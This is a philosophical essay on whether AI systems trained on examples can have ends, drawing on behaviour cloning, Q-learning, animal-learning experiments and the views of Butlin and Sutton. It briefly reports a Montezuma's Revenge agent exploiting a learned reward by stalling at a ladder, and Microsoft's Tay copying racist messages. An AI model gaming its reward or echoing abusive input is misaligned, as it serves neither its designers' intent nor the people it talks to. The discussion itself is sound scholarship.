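# Can AI systems trained on examples have ends? Imitation, goals and the opacity of learned decisions

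## What an end is, and how machines learn from examples

An end is an outcome that someone or something acts to bring about. Philosophers distinguish a final end, which an agent seeks for its own sake, from an instrumental end, which it seeks as a step towards another end. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give an example from chess, where a player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win. Programmers who write a chess or route-finding program by hand have to state what counts as success. For many of today's AI systems, engineers instead collect examples of what people or other programs did and adjust a network until its outputs match them, and nobody writes down what the network should aim at. People disagree about whether such a system can have ends, partly because they use the word "end" for different things.

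Suppose a small wheeled robot is in a maze with a charging dock in one corner. A green lamp on the dock is lit while the dock has power. Operators steer the robot to the dock by remote control several thousand times, from many starting points, and a computer records what the camera showed and which way the operator turned at every junction. The lamp is lit in all the recordings. Engineers then use the recordings to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Afterwards the robot drives without an operator and reaches the dock from most starting points. The recordings contain only pictures and turns, with no label to tell the robot that the dock matters.

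A hand-written planner would do the same job differently. It stores a map of the maze and the coordinates of the dock. It numbers the dock's square 0, the neighbouring squares 1, their neighbours 2, and so on until every square has a number. At each step, it steers the robot to a square with a lower number. The goal is one line of the program, so an engineer can send the robot somewhere else by changing only the coordinates.

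The fitted network has no such line, even when its teacher had one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that the "expert" a network copies can be an algorithm, and that the copy may run faster than the original and handle larger problems. The planner could therefore have produced the maze recordings. In that case the teacher would have had a goal, but the training data would contain only its moves.

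The best-known warning about machine purposes is about goals that people specify. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people who cannot interfere with a running machine need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. His examples are a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles that cannot be sold, and a war machine trained on a game whose rules for victory leave out national survival. Even the learning machines he described, which played checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, were given a standard, the difference between won and lost games, and adjusted how they weighted pieces and positions to fit it. Van Roy still quotes the warning to introduce the problem of badly specified rewards.

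Nobody deliberately gave the maze robot a purpose. Either it has no purpose to worry about, or it learned an unchecked one from its examples.

### Four senses of "end"

An *assigned purpose* is what designers or users want a system to do, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. The robot has one, since its makers want it to keep itself charged, and so does a doorstop. In its July 2026 system card for the language model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the later part of training aims at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls a constitution. A system with an assigned purpose can still do something else, and in writing about the constitution Anthropic promises to be open about the ways in which the model's behaviour "comes apart from our intentions".

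An *as-if end* is an end that observers attribute to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. Someone who sets the robot down at an arbitrary junction and assumes it is heading for the dock will predict most of its turns correctly, without needing to know how the network works inside. How good the attribution is depends on how well other descriptions predict the same turns. If "it follows the left-hand wall" predicted them equally well, there would be little reason to mention the dock.

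A *represented end* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and causes actions because they lead to that outcome. The planner's stored coordinates qualify. Whether the network has a represented end is an open question, and a record of its driving may not settle it. Some of its internal activity might track the dock's position without affecting the steering. Or it might steer correctly using many associations between views and turns, none of which stands for a destination.

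Many current robots receive a goal as an instruction in words. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot placing a mug, and distinguishes the position the mug is meant to reach from the position the robot's sensors later measure. The maze robot gets no instruction. If anything in it represents the dock as a destination, that came from training on routes.

An *end of one's own* is an end that the system adopted and could question or give up for reasons. A traveller on the way to the station may hear that the trains are on strike, or decide the trip isn't worth making, and go home. The maze robot and the planner have no ends of their own, because neither can respond to an argument.

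A system can have an end in one sense and lack it in another. The planner has every kind of end except an end of its own. A robot that drives at random because it was trained on poor recordings has only an assigned purpose. So a philosopher who says the maze robot has no ends and an engineer who says it does may both be right, if the philosopher means an end of its own and the engineer means an as-if end.

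### Fitting a network to examples

*Imitation training* adjusts a system so that its outputs match recorded examples. The recordings consist of pairs of a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it. The network works as a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, and π(a|s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. Training lowers a quantity that engineers call the loss:

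L = −(1/N) · Σ log π(a|s)

The loss is the average of −log π(a|s) over all N recorded pairs. At a crossing with four possible moves, an untrained network might give each a probability of 0.25. If the operator went left there, the pair adds −log 0.25, or about 1.39, to the sum. Once training has raised the probability of "left" to 0.9, the pair adds only 0.11. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.01, the pair would add 4.6. The training procedure calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over the recordings.

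Where the operators disagreed, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often they chose each move. If eight in ten went left and two in ten went right at the same view, the best-fitting policy gives 0.8 to left and 0.2 to right, even if the right-hand corridor is a dead end. The formula has no term for the dock, the length of the route or the state of the battery. A wrong turn that delays the robot by ten seconds and one that sends it down a stairwell add the same amount to the loss if the network gave the recorded move the same probability in each case. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning "how" the expert solves a task, and contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning "why" by inferring an objective from the expert's behaviour.

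When the actions are movements, researchers call the method behaviour cloning. The first stage of training a language model uses the same loss. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective of that stage as the sum of the log-probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. The objective for later fine-tuning on demonstrations has the same form, but only the tokens of the desired answer count. Raising these sums is the same as lowering L. In the robot's examples, the operators all drove to one dock, but people wrote the text on the internet for all kinds of purposes.

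### Reward, and the stages of a current language model

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a system according to a numerical reward that follows its actions, often several steps later. A maze robot trained this way would need no recorded routes. It would move about, at first more or less at random, and the training program would register 1 when it touched the dock and 0 otherwise. Moves that came before a 1 would become more probable in similar situations. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward, so Wiener's warning applies. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which researchers fitted a reward to people's choices between clips of play. The trained system climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top. People had preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, and the fitted reward treated that progress as valuable in itself. The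 reward is part of the training set-up, and the finished network can run without it.

Language models of 2026 commonly go through both kinds of training. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields the *base model*, which has been trained only to predict the next token. Mid-training continues on selected mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as the typical amount and describes the stage as preparation for reinforcement learning. The model learns to check its work, backtrack and split a problem into subgoals, and reward training then amplifies these habits. The guide cites a comparison in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, which had much reasoning text in its mid-training, but failed entirely on Llama, which did not.

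The next stage is post-training, which *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations. Preference tuning relies on a learned model of what people like. Reinforcement learning uses a program to score the model's outputs, such as a test that checks whether its code works.

Not all developers follow this order. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two rounds of fine-tuning followed by several of reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that three of its models, including the largest, were fine-tuned on demonstrations after reinforcement learning, and that two others in the family had no reinforcement learning. Most of the demonstrations came from other AI models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and for part of the training the developers did not filter out incorrect ones. The phrase "a system trained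 on examples" therefore describes a base model exactly, but it describes many finished assistants only in part, to a degree that varies by developer.

### Telling a goal from a habit

Psychologists studying rats faced the same problem as the one raised by the maze robot. In the 1930s, Edward Tolman held that purpose and expectation guide a rat through a maze. Clark Hull explained the same behavior as a set of responses triggered by stimuli, and advised his colleagues to regard the animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot". *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the experiments that their disagreement prompted.

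In one of them, rats start from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and find food in the west arm, which lies to their right. A rat that has learned where the food is and a rat that has learned to turn right behave identically during training. The experimenter then releases the rats from the south arm. After limited training, most turn left, towards the old location of the food, but after long training most turn right, as they did before.

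A more direct test, *outcome devaluation*, came into use in the 1980s. The experimenter makes the outcome worthless and watches whether the behaviour stops. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, it eats the pellets and receives an injection that makes it ill, until it will no longer eat them. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing delivers nothing, because a rat that received a pellet after each press could learn afresh to leave the lever alone. If it presses less from the start, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Bouton calls such behaviour a goal-directed action. A rat that keeps pressing for food it would refuse is acting from habit.

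The amount of practice alone does not determine whether a rat's behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. Bouton reports that rats trained to press during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other set-ups produce habits after about 360. Habits formed when every tone brought a pellet, but pressing stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did. Goodman adds that the devaluation test is consistent with the maze results, since devaluing the food affects rats that learned the place but has relatively little effect on rats that learned the turn.

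For the maze robot, the equivalent is to switch off the dock, so that the lamp goes dark and the dock no longer charges anything. If the robot still drives there, its driving resembles a habit. If it turns away or looks for another dock, it behaves as though charging were its goal.

The result needs careful reading in either case. A robot whose weights no longer change cannot learn from one failed charge that the dock is dead. It has to detect this through its camera, which may not show it. Studies of people have had a similar problem. Two research teams had volunteers eat a food until they were full of it, found that many kept pressing keys to earn more, and concluded that one day's practice was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the food still had value for these people, who might have wanted it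 for later. They used money instead, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of their 107 participants then behaved in a goal-directed way. Apparent habits were more common where the devaluation had worked less well or the participant had misunderstood the instructions.

What the test shows also depends on which outcome the experimenter has devalued. The hand-written planner would drive to the dock even when it has no power, because its goal is only a pair of coordinates. Yet the planner has a represented end if anything does. If a robot keeps driving to a dock with no power, that is evidence that charging is not its end, but arriving at the dock still could be.

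A robot that stops is not a clear case either. If the recordings had shown operators braking at dark lamps, stopping would be another copied response. The recordings included no dark lamps, so no example would have taught the robot to stop, but it could still stop merely because the picture is unfamiliar. Bouton's experiments address the corresponding worry with a second group of rats, which get the same pellets and injections, but the pellets on different days from the injections. For the robot, an experimenter could repaint a working dock. If the robot avoids that dock too, its reaction to the dark lamp has nothing to do with power.

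### Copying actions and copying results

Researchers who study animal learning also distinguish *imitation* from *emulation*, a distinction that the phrase "imitation training" tends to hide. Imitation means copying a demonstrator's bodily actions, and emulation means bringing about the same result by any actions. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, separated the two using a peanut at the bottom of a narrow upright tube. A chimpanzee can get the nut only by carrying water in its mouth and spitting it into the tube until the nut floats up. In an earlier study, 7 of 44 chimpanzees had worked this out.

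Tennie and colleagues tested animals that had not solved the task. Some saw a chimpanzee spit water into the tube, and others saw a person pour water in from a bottle. The second group had no bottle, so they could succeed only by using an action they had not seen. Both demonstrations raised the success rate, and neither raised it more than the other, so seeing the result was enough to help the animals succeed.

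The experiment does not show that apes cannot copy actions. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* cites tests in which trained apes reproduced new bodily movements on request, though less faithfully than children. Researchers also have not agreed on whether an animal that emulates must understand the demonstrator's goal. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, they first assumed that seeing the result could be enough for emulation, but later work with infants and human-raised chimpanzees suggested some understanding of goals.

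The loss in behaviour cloning rewards imitation in the psychologists' sense, because it scores how closely the network's actions match the recorded ones. But the trained network may not work by copying actions. If somebody blocks the corridor that all the recorded routes used, a robot that has stored turns will drive into the barrier or stop. A robot that takes a detour no operator ever drove, and arrives at the dock, has reproduced the result by other means, although nothing in its training scored results. The name "imitation training" therefore describes how engineers adjust the network, not what the network contains afterwards.

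Engineers cannot settle that matter by inspection. A decision rule is *opaque* when people cannot follow how it works even with full access to it. The maze network is opaque because its makers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain a single left turn. Wiener had already observed that automation deprives designers of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, but the designers of his checkers machines still knew what the play was for. With a network fitted to examples, both the purpose and the reasoning are in doubt. Can such a system have ends, and in which of the four senses? Does the opacity of its decision rule count against its having ends, or only make them hard to detect?

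## The view that imitation gives no ends and reward training does

One answer depends more on how a system was trained than on how it behaves now. Machine-learning researchers routinely call systems trained on reward "agents", but seldom use the word for an image classifier or a spam filter. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argued that this usage reflects a real difference, because reward training produces systems that have goals and fitting a network to correct answers does not. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion about language models by a different argument.

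Butlin looks for the minimum that separates agents from everything else. He thinks an agent need not make plans, feel emotions or reflect on its motives, as people do. An agent in his sense pursues goals, so its actions succeed or fail according to whether they help it reach them. A glacier pushes rocks about without succeeding or failing at anything. A heart can succeed or fail at pumping, but nobody considers it an agent, so a theory of agency has to explain what the heart lacks.

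### The bird and the image classifier

Butlin starts from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at various things as it explores, and finds that red pellets are good to eat. Its visual system enters a certain state, R, whenever a red pellet is in view. After some tasty pellets, the bird comes to peck whenever it is in R. Dretske counts the pecking as an action on three conditions:

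1. R is correlated with something in the environment, here red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with red pellets.

When all three hold, Dretske says that R represents the pellets. In a thin sense, the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it, and the belief causes the peck because of what the belief is about.

Learning is essential to this theory. Without that requirement, a thermostat would be acting when its internal state tracks low temperature and switches on the heating, and so would the scarlet gilia, a wild flower, when it changes colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same link between a state and a behaviour, and asked why only learning should count. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew, and he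 mostly accepts Dretske's learning requirement. Neither Butlin nor Dretske would count the hand-written maze planner as an agent, because it learned nothing.

Butlin objects that Dretske's theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned a probability to each category for a given picture, and the training program then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. After training, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda". The pattern causes that answer because it correlates with pandas, which allowed the weights connecting it to the right label to survive the adjustments. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions.

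Butlin thinks this refutes the theory, because AlexNet performs a function, as the heart does, but doesn't pursue anything. A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet is a very simple agent. Butlin's case at this point rests on the intuition that AlexNet isn't an agent, and on whether he can identify a difference between AlexNet and agents that explains this intuition.

### Moves that pay off later

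The difference he names is in the feedback. AlexNet's training is an example of *supervised learning*, which fits a system to pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Imitation training has the same form. The feedback after each output is the right answer, and the network's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number that doesn't reveal the right answer, and each output helps determine what the system meets next. A move that brings no reward may therefore still be the only way to reach a later one that does.

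Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces an output because that output contributes to good results over a whole episode of interaction. He proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the process has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

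His main example is a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each move the training program calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the move just earned, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the error is positive, the old estimate was too low, and the program raises it.

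Suppose the maze robot learns in this way. At junction J, a left turn leads straight to a weak charging pad, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. A right turn gives a reward of 0 and leads to junction K, where driving ahead reaches the dock, gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. All estimates start at 0, and γ is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the program corrects the whole error each time.

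| Run | Move | Error | New estimate for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right at J | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ahead at K | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Left at J | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Right at J | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |

From then on the robot usually turns right at J, although that turn has never been rewarded. Credit for reaching the dock has moved back one step. If there were a junction before J, the move from there to J would come to be worth 8.1. The program has to make the robot occasionally try moves that look worse, because a robot that always took the best-looking move would have kept going to the pad after the second run. Real systems correct only part of the error at each step, so they need many more runs.

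Now suppose that operators drive the same route and engineers fit a network to the recordings. The loss adds −log π(right|J) to −log π(ahead|K). Each term has its own correct answer and can be computed without the other. The term for J would be the same if the dock gave a reward of 10, gave none or had been removed. Engineers could shuffle the order of the recorded pairs without changing the loss. The operators may have turned right because the dock lay that way, but the training procedure uses only the fact that they turned right.

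Language models complicate this slightly, because when a model predicts a later word badly, training also adjusts the calculations it made at earlier words. The model can therefore learn to prepare for later words. But the earlier words themselves are fixed, because they come from the recorded text, so training never tests what would have followed if the model had chosen a different one.

### Where Butlin draws the line

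Systems can be sensitive to consequences in different ways. R-Max, which Butlin discusses, keeps tables of where each action leads and how much reward each situation gives, and looks several steps ahead before it moves. Monte Carlo control, a much cruder method, plays many complete runs, records how much reward followed each move, and averages the totals. It never works out where a move leads. Butlin counts systems of both kinds as agents, because in both the effect of a move on later situations influences what the system learns to do.

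He excludes systems that solve bandit problems, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In these problems, a player has to find the best of several levers with unknown payouts. The player learns and receives rewards, but pulling one lever doesn't change what the player faces next, so there is no delayed benefit to exploit.

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, and then use it with its weights fixed. Butlin still regards such a system as an agent. He argues that whether an output is an action depends on the process that led to it, and a frozen system's outputs still come from the right sort of process. For the same reason, systems become agents gradually. An untrained robot turns at random, and learning explains more and more of its turns as training goes on.

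This emphasis on the past comes from the *selected-effects theory* of biological function. On this theory, the heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts spread through the population by pumping. Persisting because of an effect isn't always enough to give something a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning repairers is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts natural selection and learning from feedback among the processes that create functions. On this account, the weights in AlexNet that respond to pandas have a function, because training kept them for what they do.

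Goals, unlike functions, belong to whole systems. The robot turns right at J because right turns there have led to greater reward by the end of the run, and only the whole robot makes runs. This kind of explanation doesn't fit AlexNet's answer "panda", which training favoured because it matched the label.

Butlin's "goal" matches none of the four senses of "end". It differs from an assigned purpose because it depends on what training did, not on what the makers wanted. It differs from an as-if end because a system with the same behaviour but a different history would not have the goal. A system can have a goal in Butlin's sense without representing any outcome, as Monte Carlo control shows. Butlin says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to behave in a goal-directed rather than a habitual way. For example, if somebody cuts the power to the dock, a robot trained by Q-learning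 still estimates the right turn at 9, and keeps turning right until new runs lower the estimate. By the psychologists' devaluation test its behaviour is habitual, but for Butlin it has a goal.

### An exact copy of an agent

Engineers can record what a reward-trained system does in each situation and train a second network on the record. Suppose they copy the Q-learning robot perfectly, so that both robots make the same turn at every junction. People sometimes use this possibility to argue that reward training is not necessary for agency. Butlin considers this case and denies that the copy is an agent.

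Butlin admits that both elements of his account apply to the copy to some extent. It learned to respond selectively, as AlexNet did. It also makes its moves for their results in a sense, because those results explain why the teacher made them. But the results entered the two systems' histories at different points. If the dock had stopped giving reward while the teacher was learning, the teacher's prediction errors would have turned negative and its estimates would have fallen. The copy would still have been trained in the same way on the same list of correct answers. For Butlin, saying that the copy turns right in order to charge is only an interpretation of that list.

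Two of the K2-Horizon models had no reinforcement learning, and most of the demonstrations they were trained on came from other AI models. If those other models acquired goals through reward training, Butlin's account implies that the two K2-Horizon models did not acquire them, however well they copied the demonstrations.

The biology behind the account gives some reason to doubt this. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping because its ancestors' hearts pumped. The newborn received a copy of the genes, and the copying process doesn't depend on what hearts do. If this kind of copying can pass on a function, it might also pass on a goal. Butlin could answer that selection has acted on the whole line of hearts, whereas nothing selected among the robot's copies. But developers do select among trained models, by testing them and discarding the ones that perform badly. The account is also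 useful only if goals survive some kinds of copying. A company that trains an assistant on reward then runs it as thousands of duplicates, none of which went through the training. If the duplicates inherit the goal and a network fitted to their outputs does not, the account needs a reason for treating the two kinds of copying so differently.

Philosophers have a more extreme version of the case. A *swampman* is a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. It walks to the nearest house and asks for a towel. If agency requires a history of learning, the swampman is not yet an agent when it does this, because it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts this conclusion and cites Shea and Ruth Millikan, another philosopher whose account of the mind depends on its history.

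That view has some plausibility, because history does settle some questions. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if no test of the paper could expose it, but it can be spent like a real note. Two systems that compute in the same way will do the same thing in the same circumstances, whatever their histories. To predict whether a robot will find its way round a barrier, or keep heading for the dock after an engineer tries to send it elsewhere, we need to know how it works now.

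Butlin argues against relying only on how a system works now. Neither AlexNet nor the Atari player does much reasoning before it produces an output, so it is hard to tell them apart by their reasoning in the moment. But a theory of present workings could be based on what the networks calculate instead of how much they reason. The Atari network estimates future reward, which AlexNet does not do. The same check might separate the Q-learning robot from its copy, because a network fitted only to moves need not have learned any such estimates. If the copy did contain the same estimates and use them in the same way, the two would differ only in their history. That history could still matter to whether a wrong turn counts as the copy's own failure, but it would not help predict the copy's next turn.

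### Sutton's argument from the lack of a right answer

Sutton holds that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. He argues that without one, no action is better than another, so a system has nothing to learn from experience. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton replied. "It doesn't change the world." His point was that predicting tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive. Patel granted that this was not a goal about the external world, but Sutton would not accept it as a substantive goal.

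Sutton is right that a model's predictions don't change the text during pretraining, which is also Butlin's point about inputs that don't depend on outputs. But once a language model is released, it does change the world, because people read its tokens and computers run them as code. Sutton himself had just described the next token as the model's action, in contrast to what the world sends back. The remaining objection is that pretraining never scored the model on these changes.

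Patel's strongest counterexample was mathematics. Reward training on top of imitation had brought models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and such a model seemed to him to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. But he conceded that these models "are in some way given that goal to find the proof", which limits his objection to language models whose training included no such goal.

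For Sutton, reward supplies the final end, and he calls the choice of reward arbitrary. A chess program's reward is winning, and a squirrel's is perhaps nuts. Instrumental ends arise through temporal-difference learning. A chess player who takes a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence immediately reinforces the move, before the game is over. The founder of a start-up learns from small signs of progress in the same way, though the payoff is ten years away. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes his design for agents that also set problems for themselves, as a baby does when it tries to get a toy to make its sound again. They do this in pursuit of reward, so they work out their own steps towards a final end that somebody else chose.

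Sutton also argues, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that no animal learns by supervised learning, because nobody can supply examples of how its muscles should twitch. A child may hear that the capital of France is Paris, but has to discover by trial which movements of the tongue produce the word. Patel had raised with him the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people could never have worked out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal, and had to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

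His example of the child fits the distinction between emulation and imitation. The child hears a result and finds its own way to it, as the chimpanzees did with the peanut in the tube, whereas a language model in pretraining is given the exact output to produce. This contrast supports Sutton's claim that the two kinds of learning differ. It doesn't establish that a system that learned in the less natural way can have no ends, which would require Butlin's argument or one like it.

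Sutton and Butlin disagree about frozen systems. Sutton objects that a language model's weights never change once people are using it, and he thinks learning that stops hardly counts as learning. Butlin's frozen robot remains an agent. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that an approach is failing and start again without any change to its weights. Sutton did not count this as learning from a surprise. Weights are also not always fixed after release. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, agreed in the podcast that the coding company Cursor updates models from its users' behaviour, though he called the method inefficient. In any case, whether a system goes on learning is a separate question from whether it has ends, since a person who could form no new memories might still be trying to get home.

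### Is predicting a token a very short game?

Another of Patel's replies threatens the distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning. He called next-token prediction "very short-horizon RL", in which the model guesses a word, is given the real one and adjusts, much as a child does after getting a word wrong. About a week later, he wrote in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that the episode is one token long and that the model receives reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true token. On this account, imitation and reinforcement learning are two ends of one scale.

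The mathematics partly supports him. If a network chooses a token at random according to its probabilities, and receives a reward of 1 when the choice matches the recorded token and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is π(a|s), the probability it assigns to the recorded token a. Raising this probability also lowers −log π(a|s), the quantity that imitation training reduces. So for a single example, both methods change the weights in the same direction, though by different amounts.

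Over many examples, imitation training and training on a reward for matching the record produce different results. At the junction where eight operators in ten went left, a network that goes left with probability p matches the record, on average, in a share 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of cases, which is highest when p is 1. Training on this reward therefore produces a robot that always goes left and matches 80 per cent of the time, while imitation training settles at a p of 0.8 and matches 68 per cent of the time. Patel could avoid the discrepancy by making the reward the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the operator's recorded turn. But then the reward would depend on the network's forecast and not on which way the robot actually turns.

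Even a perfect equivalence would not make a base model an agent by Butlin's standard. If every episode ends after one output, there is no next situation, so the term γQ(s′, a′) disappears and the error shrinks to R − Q(s, a). This is a kind of bandit problem in which the levers change each time, and Butlin excludes bandit problems. He can also accept that the scale is continuous, since credit can be passed back one step in a two-token episode and further in longer ones.

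Patel's position is close to Butlin's. He wrote that developers first build a model by pure imitation and then use reinforcement learning to make it "a coherent agent with goals and self-awareness". He was not trying to show that base models have substantive goals, and he disagrees with Sutton mainly about whether imitation is a good place to start. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, began with human games. Its successor AlphaZero began with none and played better, but both were superhuman.

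### Models that get both kinds of training

In 2022, Butlin concluded that base language models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were not agents. Their outputs never affected their inputs during training, so they could not have learned to exploit such effects. In use, he noted, each word a model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so it would be useful to be able to choose a word for the sake of later words. But he thought training had given the models no way to acquire that ability. Researchers have since reported signs of planning inside networks trained by imitation. Butlin had allowed that a model might do something like this, looking ahead to possible later words merely to predict the next one better, but he did not think this would amount to agency.

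He did think base models were a large step towards it. A chatbot would be taking instrumental actions if it could predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, judge which of the resulting conversations was best, and choose its reply on that basis. Imitation could supply the prediction, but the judging would have to come from somewhere else.

By then OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with people rating how well it responded to prompts. Butlin mentioned this system without saying whether it had ends, and the answer under his conditions depends on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, each output changes the input for the next and the rating comes at the end, so training can favour an early token for what it makes possible later. If the whole response is the output and every prompt stands alone, nothing the model writes affects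 what it meets next, as in the slot machine case. Butlin treated whole sentences as the outputs when he discussed translation programs, which suggests the second, stricter way of counting.

Much of the reward training that developers use in 2026 avoids this difficulty. A model that learns to repair software runs a test, reads the error message and tries again, so what it does changes what it reads next, however one counts outputs. Patel notes that an episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens with a reward only for the outcome. That signal is crude, but so is the one in Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts. By his standard, models trained in this way are agents, and a safety researcher who shares his view would look for unwanted goals at the stage of training that made them agents.

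A model trained with reward may still produce text that is not an action. Butlin says that agents also produce outputs that are not actions, and a language model's grammar and most of its knowledge come from imitation. Other outputs come from both imitation and reward. Backtracking, for example, begins in mid-training, and reward training amplifies it. On Butlin's account, backtracking becomes an action to the extent that the reward explains it. Nobody has a settled way of measuring how much the reward explains, and some developers make this even harder to estimate by fine-tuning on demonstrations after reinforcement learning.

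Sutton's statements from 2026 are hard to apply to these models. The journalist 金 (2026), in the Chinese article *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, reports that he told the World AI Conference in July that large language models are limited because they have no goals, and that without a reward signal they cannot judge their own behaviour. But The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* covers another speech, in which he criticised only "ordinary" generative AI. There he said that Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, AlphaGo and the theorem-proving system AlphaProof were capable of true discovery because they have extra features that let them evaluate what they produce. Claude Code runs on a large language model but can test the code it writes, so the two speeches agree only if the first was about models that learn from human examples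 and have no such check.

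## The view that ends require judgement, commitment or life

Butlin and Sutton both allow that reward training can give a machine goals. Other authors think neither reward nor imitation is enough. They require something close to an end of one's own, which an agent could question and give up for a reason, and they disagree about what a machine would need to have one. Some think it would need moral judgement. Others think it would have to be capable of commitment or of meaning what it says, or that it would have to keep itself in existence. Most of them are arguing about ethics, responsibility or language, so applying their conclusions to ends requires a further step.

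### Copying what people do

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter to learn conversation from its users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use Tay to illustrate a general fault in teaching machines values by example. Tay had learned how its users behaved, but their behaviour didn't show that anyone ought to behave that way.

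Kim and colleagues adopt a version of the *is–ought gap*, the principle that no valid argument leads from premises that only describe the world to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. For example, "Lying is unethical" doesn't follow from "Many people find deception to be unethical", which only describes what people think. Kim and colleagues accept that such an argument would work with the added premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those are. But that premise is itself an "ought", and no observation of people could justify it.

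Better examples don't remove the problem. Engineers who wanted to train a system only on the behaviour of unprejudiced people would need a way to recognise them. Psychologists have found that people often discriminate, or favour their own group, without noticing it and against their own convictions. Professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases are as vulnerable to bias as other people's. Engineers therefore need a standard that did not come from the examples to decide which examples are good enough.

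This argument is hard to fault as a claim about justification, but it doesn't show that a system trained by imitation has no ends. A child in a family of thieves may come to want to steal, although no valid argument leads from what her parents do to what she should do. The is–ought gap limits what people can conclude from premises, whereas training adjusts a network's weights and may give it an end that nobody could defend. The argument therefore counts against copied ends only if having an end of one's own involves being able to justify it. Kim and colleagues come close to this view. On their account of action, which they take from the tradition of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, behaviour is free action only when the agent has reasons for it, meaning considerations, good or bad, that the agent consciously takes to justify the choice.

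### Testing a plan against a principle

Their remedy is to have people write the ethical part of a machine as explicit rules, and to use machine learning only to find out facts. Each rule is an *action plan* of the form "if conditions C hold, do A". They write it as C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), which means that agent a takes C to justify A.

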